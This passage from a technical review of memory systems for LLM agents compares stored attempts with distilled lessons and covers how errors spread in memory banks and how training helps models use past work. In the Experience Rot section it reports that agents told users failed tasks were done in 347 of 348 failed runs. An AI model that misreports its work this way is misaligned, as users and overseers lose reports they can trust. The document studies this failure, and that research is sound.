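Banning edits raised accuracy from 43.2% to 64.0% when the model could still delete lessons. Deletion helped, since accuracy was only 50.0% when the model could neither edit nor delete. Hiding the old lessons in that setting raised accuracy to 70.0%, probably because a model that reads a faulty lesson tends to build on it. The researchers call editing the most damaging step, but in these figures hiding the old lessons raised accuracy about as much as banning edits.

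Hiding the old lessons is impractical, however, because a model that can't see them can't avoid repeating them. In a version with eight puzzles per update, the hidden store grew to nearly five times as many entries as the visible one and eventually no longer fitted in the prompt. Hiding the lessons didn't improve accuracy in that version either.

The researchers attribute the last gap in the table, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. But the stored solutions were programs, and the agent's job was to write programs. When the bank held the solutions in ordinary language, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with the best lessons. Raw attempts may therefore have done better here mostly because they gave the agent code to reuse.

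Updating the lessons less often also reduced the harm. A model that updated them after every 32 puzzles reached 59.0%, compared with 43.2% for one that updated them after every puzzle.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The researchers gave four models full control over their own notes in a coding agent and tested each on 50 puzzles. All four improved at first and then declined.

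| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring from the best score exaggerates the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Comparing with no memory is fairer. At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them, GLM 5.2 gained nothing from them, and the other two models did worse with them.

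Some of the harm comes from models relying too heavily on stored lessons. With spoiled lessons in memory, GPT-5.4's score rose from 47.9% to 66.3% when it used a prompt found by automatic search. That prompt instructed the model to work out the rule from the examples first and to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

Editing a lesson may be safer when there is evidence that it is wrong. The most effective update method in Memp revises a memory only after the agent has used it and failed, and gives the model the failed attempt to use in the revision. It beat the next best method by only 0.7 points in reward, but the agent also needed 14 fewer steps.

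### Where distilled lessons win

Raw attempts did less well on AppWorld than on ALFWorld, even in the comparison by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The two GPT models did best with raw attempts. Qwen3.5-27B solved 66% of the AppWorld tasks without memory, 73% with all the attempts and 76% with ACE when ACE was given the true outcomes. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 68% without memory, 66% with all the attempts and 74%, its best result, with ACE without the true outcomes. But it solved only 60% when ACE was given the true outcomes. Accurate feedback shouldn't make lessons that much worse, so differences of a few points in this table mean little.

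Researchers other than ACE's designers have also found that it helps on AppWorld. When Jayaram and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of tasks solved rose from 72.0% to 80.4%. One reason raw attempts do better in ALFWorld may be that its tasks follow only six routines, so an old attempt often fits a new task almost step for step. AppWorld's apps offer 457 operations, which an agent can combine in many more ways.

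A weaker model can also benefit from a stronger one's experience. In Memp, when Qwen2.5-14B planned trips using memories built by GPT-4o, it completed 5% more of the tasks and needed 1.6 fewer steps on average. The experiment doesn't separate the value of scripts from that of full attempts. Some of the benefit can be lost in the transfer. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that learns both how to write its notes and what to put in them. It reports a 4–7% smaller loss than ACE when notes move from a strong model to a weak one. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so no single length seems right for every task.

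Explanations can make even correct examples more useful. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the five most similar past questions with their correct answers. In another condition, each example also included a critique by a model that was given the correct answer. The critique had to restate that answer, explain why it was right in this case and add a broader lesson.

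On a task about sorting items by several conditions, Mixtral 8x22B scored 60.8% with plain examples, 81.6% with critiques written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and 85.6% when a summary of all the critiques was added. The total gain of 24.8 points was the largest in the study. Critiques helped GPT-4o mini on three of four tests of predicting which games, books, anime or films a person would choose, but barely helped it on factual questions.

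The summary worked badly by itself. Mixtral scored 27.6% with it, compared with 60.4% with no help. For the two OpenAI models, critiques attached to individual examples beat the summary in 12 of 14 comparisons. The critique study therefore supports storing written lessons and, like the ALFWorld results, suggests that they work best alongside the cases they came from.

Hassell and colleagues also tested how easily critiques sway a model. They put the test question itself in the prompt with either the correct answer or a wrong one. On a task about medical citations, Mixtral was equally accurate either way, so it was ignoring the answer. When they added a critique arguing for the answer, Mixtral was 51.6 points more accurate with the correct answer than with the wrong one. An explanation can therefore persuade a model that ignores a bare answer, even when the explanation is wrong.

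### How much a model can use

The best number of lessons to give an agent seems to depend on the model. Jayaram and colleagues had each model learn from its own attempts at AppWorld's practice tasks, then gave it different numbers of guidelines.

| Model | Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% |
| | 12 general rules | 82.7% |
| | 47, each found in at least two lessons | 85.7% |
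| | All 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% |
| | About 29, selected for each task | 55.4% |
| | All 199 | 51.2% |

The 12 rules came from asking a model for a small set of highly relevant advice. They read well but gave DeepSeek less than a third of the benefit of the full set of 191 guidelines. Most of those guidelines came from a single lesson each, and a summary tends to drop such one-off points.

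The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with a selection of guidelines than with all of them. The difference is about seven tasks out of 168, and the researchers treat anything under about five as noise. But they compared several selections on the test tasks themselves, so the best score may be partly luck. The finding is plausible but needs to be repeated on new tasks. Adding guidelines didn't help every strong model. GLM-5 solved 87.5% of tasks with or without its 72 guidelines, although a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, rose from 87.8% to 93.2% in a different agent when given all 164 of its own.

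The same rule may not hold for attempts. On AppWorld, GPT-5 mini solved only 14% of tasks without memory, but it did best, at 23%, with every attempt in its prompt. On WebShop, it did better with 32 attempts than with all of them. Model strength alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many attempts to show.

### Choosing between them

The evidence for storing raw attempts is strongest when a new task repeats an old routine and the stored attempt was correct. ALFWorld and the grid puzzles meet these conditions, and raw attempts helped both strong and weak models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues deliberately used attempts that contained useful information, so their results may not apply to a memory bank full of failures. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues found that models often copy from wrong drafts, and ReasoningBank's results suggest that a failed attempt is better stored as a warning.

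The evidence favours lessons over raw attempts when the new task differs from the old ones. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini notes from other coding benchmarks, general insights helped it more than raw trajectories did. Lessons also did better on WebArena, which covers varied websites. They usually use fewer tokens too, because they are much shorter than full trajectories. Strong models can often use a long list of lessons, while a weak model may need software to pick out a few.

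For a bank that will keep growing, the evidence favours storing both attempts and lessons. Even if the agent reads only the lessons, the bank can keep the attempts they came from. If a lesson is wrong, a model can then write a new one from those attempts instead of editing the old one. In the Eastmere case, the full record would show that the takeaway about comparison towns came from a question about road injuries in a lockdown year, a detail missing from the takeaway.

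## How do mistakes in memory spread, and what limits them?

A memory bank that stores both attempts and lessons also stores their mistakes. An agent that reads a faulty entry may repeat the mistake, and its new attempt then enters the bank, where later runs can find it.

### Why agents repeat what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a tendency they call "experience-following": the more a new question resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans a car's path a few seconds ahead, and the third identifies attacks in network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four past attempts.

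The researchers measured how similar each question was to the retrieved one and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. For health records, they compared the questions by their embeddings and the programs with a plagiarism detector. As the banks filled and closer matches became available, the running averages of both measures rose. This correlation doesn't show that the agent copied the stored outputs, because similar questions often have similar correct answers.

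Experiments that change the stored outputs give better evidence. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's own paths with correct ones. From the start, the agent did worse with its own paths than with the correct ones, and the gap grew when the bank accepted every attempt or only those an LLM judge selected. When the bank accepted only paths close to the correct one, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own paths. In a separate test, random errors in the initial entries lowered performance within 500 tasks, even though no new attempts entered the bank.

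An agent can also follow an entry that used to be right. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a meeting and lists the participants under "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames this field "guests" and ignores the old name without giving an error. When the agent schedules the next meeting, the tool definition in its context shows the new name, but it writes "attendees" again. The service saves an event with no participants, and the agent reports success.

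In some of the tests, the documentation didn't explain what a setting meant, such as whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority. Across six models, agents succeeded in these tests 63% of the time without experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. When the documentation was complete, success after a change fell from 46% for agents with one earlier task to 26% for agents with ten. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting.

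In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. A memory bank that labeled runs using these reports would store the failures as successes.

If a stored answer has more influence when the new question is more similar to the stored one, a wrong answer should have the most influence on a retry, where the two questions are identical. This is an inference, since neither group tested the same faulty entry on both an identical question and a similar one. It fits Verma's finding that small code models often reproduced their own failed programs when they retried.

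The same closeness should make a correct entry especially useful on a retry. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) retested agents on tasks where they had repaired a mistake. The repairs still held 76.9% of the time for agents with stored lessons, compared with 52.4% for agents that simply retried.

A faulty entry probably influences each answer less when it is used for similar questions than when the same question is retried, but it can affect many more answers. The wrong Eastmere answer mainly causes errors when someone asks about Eastmere again, whereas a bad rule about council press releases could lead to a wrong answer on every question about local traffic schemes.

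### Choosing what to add and delete

Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding attempts to a bank, each starting from the same 100 to 180 entries.

| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an LLM judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

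Adding every attempt to memory made two of the agents perform worse than adding none. Using an LLM judge to select attempts helped the health-records agent a great deal, but the driving agent still performed worse than it did with its starting bank. Only strict selection clearly helped all three agents, but it used the correct answer to every task as a stand-in for a human reviewer, and few users would check that much work. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to its judge's mistakes, perhaps because a slightly wrong lesson does less damage than a wrong answer the agent can copy.

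The researchers also tested a rule that deletes entries with poor records. If the agent has retrieved an entry on $m$ tasks, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the rule deletes it when

$$m > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j \le \beta.$$

For health records with true outcomes, $n$ was 5 and $\beta$ was 0.7. If an entry was used in six tasks and the agent answered four correctly, the entry averages 0.67, which is below $\beta$, so the rule deletes it.

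When deletion relied on true outcomes, it raised the three agents' scores from 38.9% to 42.7%, from 50.9% to 51.8% and from 63.3% to 67.7%. When it relied on the LLM judge's ratings instead, the health-records agent gained less than a point, while the driving agent lost 3 points and the network agent lost 7.6. A poor judge can lead an agent to delete good entries as well as admit bad ones. A simpler rule removed entries the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period. It doesn't target mistakes, but it shrank the banks by 60% to 85% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points.

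Even a true outcome can lead to a false lesson, because a sound decision can fail by chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, created 256 routine tasks, each with two tools and a log showing that one was clearly more reliable. In the previous run, an agent had used the more reliable tool and hit a one-off error. A model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instruction for failures. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with the full log in its prompt.

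Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool an average of 11.6% of the time with this lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time with the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was about 18 percentage points when nothing in the log indicated whether failures were independent, and 4 points when the log included a statement that they were. Without that statement, it may be reasonable to suspect a fault in the better tool, so only the 4-point effect is clearly an error.

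Changing the instruction for writing lessons reduced the problem with almost no downside. Telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand cut the rate to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% when the model used one instruction for both successes and failures and could answer that nothing needed to change.

Another safeguard, which takes more compute, is to test each lesson before storing it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what should result. The agent then runs with and without the lesson on tasks it should help with, on near misses designed to expose a rule that is too broad, and on tasks the agent already solves. The lesson is stored only if it helps enough on the first group and does little harm on the other two. If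 a lesson works only in a narrower range of cases, the system limits it to those cases and tests it once more. With these checks, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful.

### How a deleted rule can return

Rewriting can spoil a lesson even when the attempts behind it are sound. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how mistakes can also spread through the attempts themselves, which they call error reproduction. Suppose the agent already had a memory bank when it was first given the Eastmere question.

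1. The agent had correctly answered a question about how many buses used a new lane, using figures from a council press release. The model drew a rule from this success: "For local traffic schemes, answer from the council's press release."
2. The Eastmere question arrives, and the lookup returns the rule. The agent reads the press release and answers that the speed limit cut injuries by 30%. An LLM judge accepts the answer, so the attempt enters the bank as a success.
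3. An engineer notices the bad rule and deletes it, but the Eastmere attempt stays.
4. The model later writes new lessons from the successful attempts. Several of them relied on press releases, so it writes: "Council announcements usually contain the evidence needed."
5. The Northwick question arrives, and the lookup returns the new rule.

Wang and colleagues divide the chance of this happening in one round of lesson-writing into three parts:

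$$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

$q$ is the chance that the model reads an attempt whose prompt contained a faulty rule, $\alpha$ is the chance that the lesson it then writes is faulty too, and $\eta$ is the chance that the bank accepts that lesson. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance that all three happen is 18%. Deleting the original rule stops it from shaping more attempts, but the old attempts can still influence new lessons. Removing those attempts would lower $q$, and testing new lessons would lower $\eta$.

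The evidence for the full cycle is weaker than the argument for it. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as harmful if the success rate was at least five points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 points. But a lesson that agents mostly retrieve for hard tasks could be flagged without causing any failures, and so could its descendants. The researchers treat the result as an association.

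Deletion can still help when the mistake exists only in the notes. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent had wrongly noted that it had to throw blocks to build a tower, when it could place them. The agent was among the weakest builders in its group. Erasing every mention of the belief significantly raised its score. The runs lasted one hour, so the test doesn't show whether the belief would eventually have returned.

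### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores attempts and their outcomes but no lessons. It prepares material for each new task in one of four modes.

- **None:** the agent reads up to five similar attempts directly.
- **Imitation:** a model extracts useful patterns of action from successful attempts.
- **Strategic:** a model turns successful attempts into a plan with intermediate goals.
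- **Corrective:** a model turns failed attempts into warnings, using one successful attempt for contrast.

After the task, the system discards any guidance it wrote. It keeps the new attempt, the outcome and a record of which mode it used.

To choose a mode $\mu$, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each mode the score

$$U(\mu) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}.$$

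$N$ is the number of tasks the system found, and $n_\mu$ is the number of those that used mode $\mu$. The sums cover only these $n_\mu$ tasks. The reward $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. The weight $w_i$ is larger for more similar and more recent tasks. The second term is an exploration bonus for modes the system has rarely tried.

Suppose the system finds ten tasks. Mode "none" has an average reward of 0.60 over six of them, and the corrective mode has 0.45 over two. With the bonus, "none" scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91 and corrective scores 0.45 + 0.54 = 0.99. The corrective mode ranks higher despite its lower average, because two tasks are too few to rule it out. The system also picks a mode at random 10% of the time.

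Wang and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each memory system learned from 500 practice attempts per benchmark before the final test on separate tasks.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | Attempts only | Lessons only | Attempts and lessons | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
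| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 33.9% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
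| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma-4-31B, it finished just behind Reflexion on ALFWorld and behind the bank with both attempts and lessons on ScienceWorld. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On average, it solved 59.9% of tasks, while attempts alone solved 53.5% and lessons alone solved 49.0%.

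Its lead over the bank that stores only attempts can't come from discarding lessons, because that bank never held any. The lead more likely comes from writing guidance for the task and choosing the mode. Another version tested storage itself by keeping the guidance and letting later tasks retrieve it. Success fell in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, it fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the losses were 3.3 and 6.7 points.

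Storing guidance therefore hurt, but reproduced errors may not be the reason. In another WebShop test, GPT-5.5 screened lessons, and the researchers added the approved ones to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set. Success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Nothing could enter that set after the test began, so stored lessons can do harm even when mistakes from new attempts are not stored and reused. The same kind of screening raised success with a lessons-only bank from 38.7% to 46.0%, which suggests that it removed some bad lessons.

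Anti-Persistence writes new guidance without using more model calls overall. It averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for attempts alone and 10.2 for lessons alone, partly because the agent finished some tasks in fewer steps. However, mistakes can still spread through old attempts. In the Eastmere case, Anti-Persistence would still store the faulty attempt as a success, and the model could draw the press-release rule from it again for the next task.

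### Lessons that lead back to their evidence

Discarding guidance also removes correct lessons. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the lessons and lets the agent check them against the attempts they came from.

They first examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. The failures came from five memory set-ups, including their own. An LLM judge traced 52% of the failures to an entry the agent had followed. In 70 of these cases, the entry was wrong. In 41, the agent applied a sound entry to a task the entry didn't cover, in 45 it misused an entry that did apply, and in 28 it passed over a better entry. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 failures.

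According to one wrong rule from ExpeL, a task to look at an object under a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. An agent that followed this rule turned on a lamp beside a vase and stopped too soon. A past attempt used to derive the rule contradicted it. In that attempt, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several steps, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

Their system, WikiTrace, would have kept a link to that attempt. For each practice attempt, a model writes up to three lessons and a diagnosis, which lists the decisions that seem to explain the outcome and the observations supporting each one. Every lesson links to the diagnosis and to the full record. On a new task, the agent gets all the lessons and is told to open the linked files when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt, and after any action fails.

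Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The agent also sometimes failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. Lee and colleagues measured this failure rate at 6.5% with the lessons alone, 4.5% with WikiTrace and 9.7% when they reran the agent without memory. Many such failures therefore happen by chance, and good lessons can prevent some. The judge traced 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons with the lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace.

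The researchers credit the improvement to the linked evidence, but the instruction to check lessons may have helped by itself. In three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace scored higher than the lessons alone even when the agent never opened a link. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so it may have become more selective. Opening a link helped most when an action had failed and the agent needed a particular fact, such as the format of a command. WikiTrace led by 17.3 points in those runs.

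### Working out which entry helped

XferAgent and the deletion rule above credit or blame every retrieved entry for the outcome of a task, including entries that made no difference. BEAM, the system in *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reruns the task, leaving out one entry at a time. For example, BEAM credits the second of three lessons if the agent succeeds with all three but fails without the second, and blames the third if the agent fails with all three but succeeds without the third.

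BEAM represents the probability that a lesson will help with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of that probability. The curve has two parameters, $\alpha$ for evidence in favour and $\beta$ for evidence against, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If both started at 1 and rose with each piece of evidence, the mean would work like XferAgent's corrected record, but the curve would also show how certain the estimate is. It would be wide for a lesson that helped on its only try and narrow for one that helped 97 times in 100. Instead of counting directly, BEAM trains a small add-on to a language model to predict both parameters from the question and the lesson, so one lesson can rate highly for one question and poorly for another. It then draws a random value from each lesson's curve and retrieves the lessons with the highest values, so uncertain lessons are sometimes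 retrieved.

On five benchmarks of reasoning and programming, BEAM raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average from 48.2% to 53.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48.6% to 54.6%. The best competing memory systems reached 49.5% and 52.1% on the same two models. Xu, Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes their method kept from spreading. The gains suggest that BEAM chose more useful lessons, but it also combines those lessons into a new note for each question, and removing that step lowered its scores.

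### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Success signal | Storage | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict addition | True outcome of every new attempt | Approved attempts | None |
| Deletion by past results | True outcome whenever the agent uses an entry | A record for each entry | None |
| Testing lessons before storage | A program that can mark every test case | Lessons, test cases and results | Runs with and without each lesson |
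| Anti-Persistence | Outcome of every practice attempt | All attempts and a log of modes | Up to one per task, often offset by shorter runs |
| WikiTrace | Outcome of every practice attempt | Attempts, diagnoses and lessons | One per stored attempt, and 17% higher running costs than lessons alone |
| BEAM | True outcome of every task | Lessons and a trained add-on | A rerun for every retrieved lesson |

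All six depend on knowing whether attempts succeeded, and in the main experiments that information came from the benchmarks. Nobody has shown that Anti-Persistence, WikiTrace or BEAM would keep its lead with an unreliable judge. The deletion results are a reason for caution, because the same rule helped when it used true outcomes but hurt two of three agents when it used an LLM judge's verdicts. WikiTrace may be the least affected by wrong labels, because an agent that doubts a lesson can still read what happened in the attempt. However, it puts every lesson in the prompt, which won't work for a very large bank.

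An agent can sometimes check for itself whether it succeeded. In the experiments with changed tools, Xu, Yin and colleagues told agents to read back what the service had saved and correct any mismatch. For agents given outdated experience, this raised the success rate from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it. The agents still made the old call first, then noticed the error and fixed it, which took more than twice as many model calls as succeeding straight away.

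Agents also copied this habit from examples. When the researchers wrote the earlier attempt themselves and had it read back the result, 84% of runs repeated the check and 88% succeeded, even though the example's call was out of date. An attempt that includes a check is therefore safer to store than one that only records what worked. But the check must be able to expose the mistake. An agent can look up a calendar event to see who is on it, but rereading the council's press release would only confirm that injuries in Eastmere fell from 200 to 140.

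## Does a model have to be trained to use its past?

Frozen models, whose weights haven't changed since release, can gain a lot from past work, as GPT-4o did from Memp's stored attempts. The remaining questions are what training adds and whether some models need it to use their past.

Training can change three parts of a memory system. The writer is the model that turns an attempt into notes. The picker is the rule that chooses which notes to retrieve. The reader, often the same model as the writer, gets those notes in its prompt and has to work out which ones apply. For the Northwick question, a good picker finds the advice about comparing towns, and a good reader follows it without looking for injury counts. Neither can help if the writer recorded only that the Eastmere answer was wrong.

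### Training the reader

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights on ALFWorld's household tasks and ScienceWorld's simulated experiments. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model reads a task and learns to predict each action of a successful attempt. Ferraz and colleagues added two similar past attempts to every training prompt, so the model was trained on the kind of prompt it would get later.

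They split each benchmark's task types into an easy group for training and a hard group for testing. For example, a model might train on cleaning objects and then be tested on heating them. The table shows success on the hard tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Retrieval added after training | Training with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Ministral 3 8B | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
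| ALFWorld, Gemma 3 4B | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 7B (long-context version) | 54.1% | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |
| ScienceWorld, Ministral 3 8B | 18.8% | 15.6% | 28.1% | 42.2% |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma 3 4B | 6.3% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 29.7% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5 7B (long-context version) | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 29.7% |

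Training alone worked well on the easy tasks (Ministral solved 98.6% of those in ALFWorld), but little of this carried over to the hard ones. On ALFWorld's hard tasks, all four models did worse with training alone than with retrieval alone. Training with retrieval gave the best result in seven of the eight rows, and Ministral still solved 97.3% of the easy ALFWorld tasks this way.

The last two columns show how much practice in reading retrieved attempts helps, because the models in both columns were trained and given the same kind of retrieved attempts. With that practice, Ministral solved 13 more of the 61 hard ALFWorld tasks, and Gemma solved 45 instead of two.

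The models had not been trained on the hard tasks, but the memory bank contained attempts at the same types of task, mostly successful ones by a scripted expert. Untrained Ministral solved 48.1% of ALFWorld's hard tasks when it could retrieve these attempts, averaged over three runs, and only 11.5% when the bank held only attempts at easy tasks. The model trained with retrieval needed fewer examples and still performed well with five attempts for each hard task type, or with attempts written by a larger language model. With an empty bank, it no longer outperformed the model trained without retrieval.

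Training a model to read past attempts may also help it use failed ones. On the hard ALFWorld tasks, where all 61 first attempts had failed, the trained Ministral model did substantially better with its own failed attempt in the prompt. On ScienceWorld, doing the same lowered its success rate. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues also had mixed results when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to recover from wrong drafts, so it's unclear how reliably training can prevent a model from copying its mistakes.

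### Giving a failed attempt credit for a later success

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately. A game of Minesweeper that ends on a mine gets no reward, even if it reveals information that would help the agent win the same board next time.

Jiang and colleagues train the reader and writer together by giving earlier attempts credit for later rewards. Their method, LaMer, gives a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model up to three attempts at each puzzle, with a reflection after each failure. If $r_n$ is the reward from attempt $n$, and the small discount for each step within an attempt is left out, the credit for that attempt is

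$$G_n = r_n + \gamma\, r_{n+1} + \gamma^2 r_{n+2} + \dots$$

Jiang and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to 0.6. If the agent fails twice and then earns a reward of 1, the third attempt gets a credit of 1, the second gets 0.6 and the first gets 0.36. The first attempt still earns the most credit when it succeeds, so training doesn't encourage the model to waste it. Each reflection earns credit from the reward of the next attempt, which trains the model to write reflections that improve that attempt.

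LaMer was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts, on tests including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

| Method | Sokoban, one try | Within three | Minesweeper, one try | Within three | WebShop, one try | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notes | 6.8% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Untrained, Reflexion | 6.4% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
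| Best ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.6% | 44.1% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% | 44.1% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

Reflections made almost no difference to the untrained model. LaMer's success rate within three tries was 12 to 19 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's, but it did worse on the first try in Minesweeper and WebShop. Training also took about twice as long because attempts at the same puzzle had to run one after another.

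The benefit extended to new types of task. After training on four other types of ALFWorld task, the LaMer model solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0% for the other model.

Some of LaMer's gain on retries may come from more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a success even without notes. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model's attempts more alike, while LaMer kept more of their diversity. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the LaMer model on blind retries, which would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of the notes.

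The experiments did vary what the model could read from earlier attempts. On Sokoban, a model trained and tested with only past trajectories reached 34.8%, while one with only reflections reached 56.4%. Using reflections instead of trajectories also raised Minesweeper from 69.5% to 80.5%, with a smaller gain on WebShop, from 89.3% to 92.8%. On all three tasks, reflections alone did slightly better than reflections and trajectories together.

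### Rewarding progress over earlier attempts

LaMer gives a failed attempt no credit unless a later one earns a reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, also reward partial progress. After each attempt, the model estimates what share of the task's steps it completed, judges whether it succeeded and writes a lesson for the memory bank. The attempt earns a bonus of

$$R = \max(\phi - \Phi,\ 0),$$

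where $\phi$ is the estimated share of steps completed and $\Phi$ is the agent's best success rate in any earlier round of attempts at the same task.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a shopping task in each round, and two succeeded in its best round so far, so $\Phi$ is 0.25. An attempt that finds the right product but buys the wrong size might have a $\phi$ of 0.6 and earn a bonus of 0.35. Once six of the eight attempts succeed in a round, $\Phi$ rises to 0.75 and the same mistake earns nothing. The bonus for partial progress therefore shrinks as the agent improves, although the formula compares progress within an attempt with success across attempts, which are different quantities.

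During training, half of the attempts at each task get lessons from the bank and half get none. A simpler version of the system reached 75.3% success on WebShop with this split, compared with 72.9% when every attempt got lessons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that giving lessons to every attempt makes the attempts too similar, so the agent settles on one strategy too early.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RetroAgent beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on all four benchmarks. The success rate rose from 77.3% with GRPO to 95.6% with RetroAgent on ALFWorld, from 66.9% to 82.3% on WebShop, from 11.2% to 38.3% on Sokoban and from 39.3% to 48.2% on Minesweeper.

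On WebShop, half of the improvement came from a change in how GRPO adds up rewards over the steps of an attempt, not from learning from past attempts.

| Training method | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with the changed reward sum | 74.7% |
| The same, with the progress bonus | 79.7% |
| The same, with lessons instead of the bonus | 78.6% |
| Both the bonus and lessons | 78.9% |
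| Both, with a trained writer | 82.3% |

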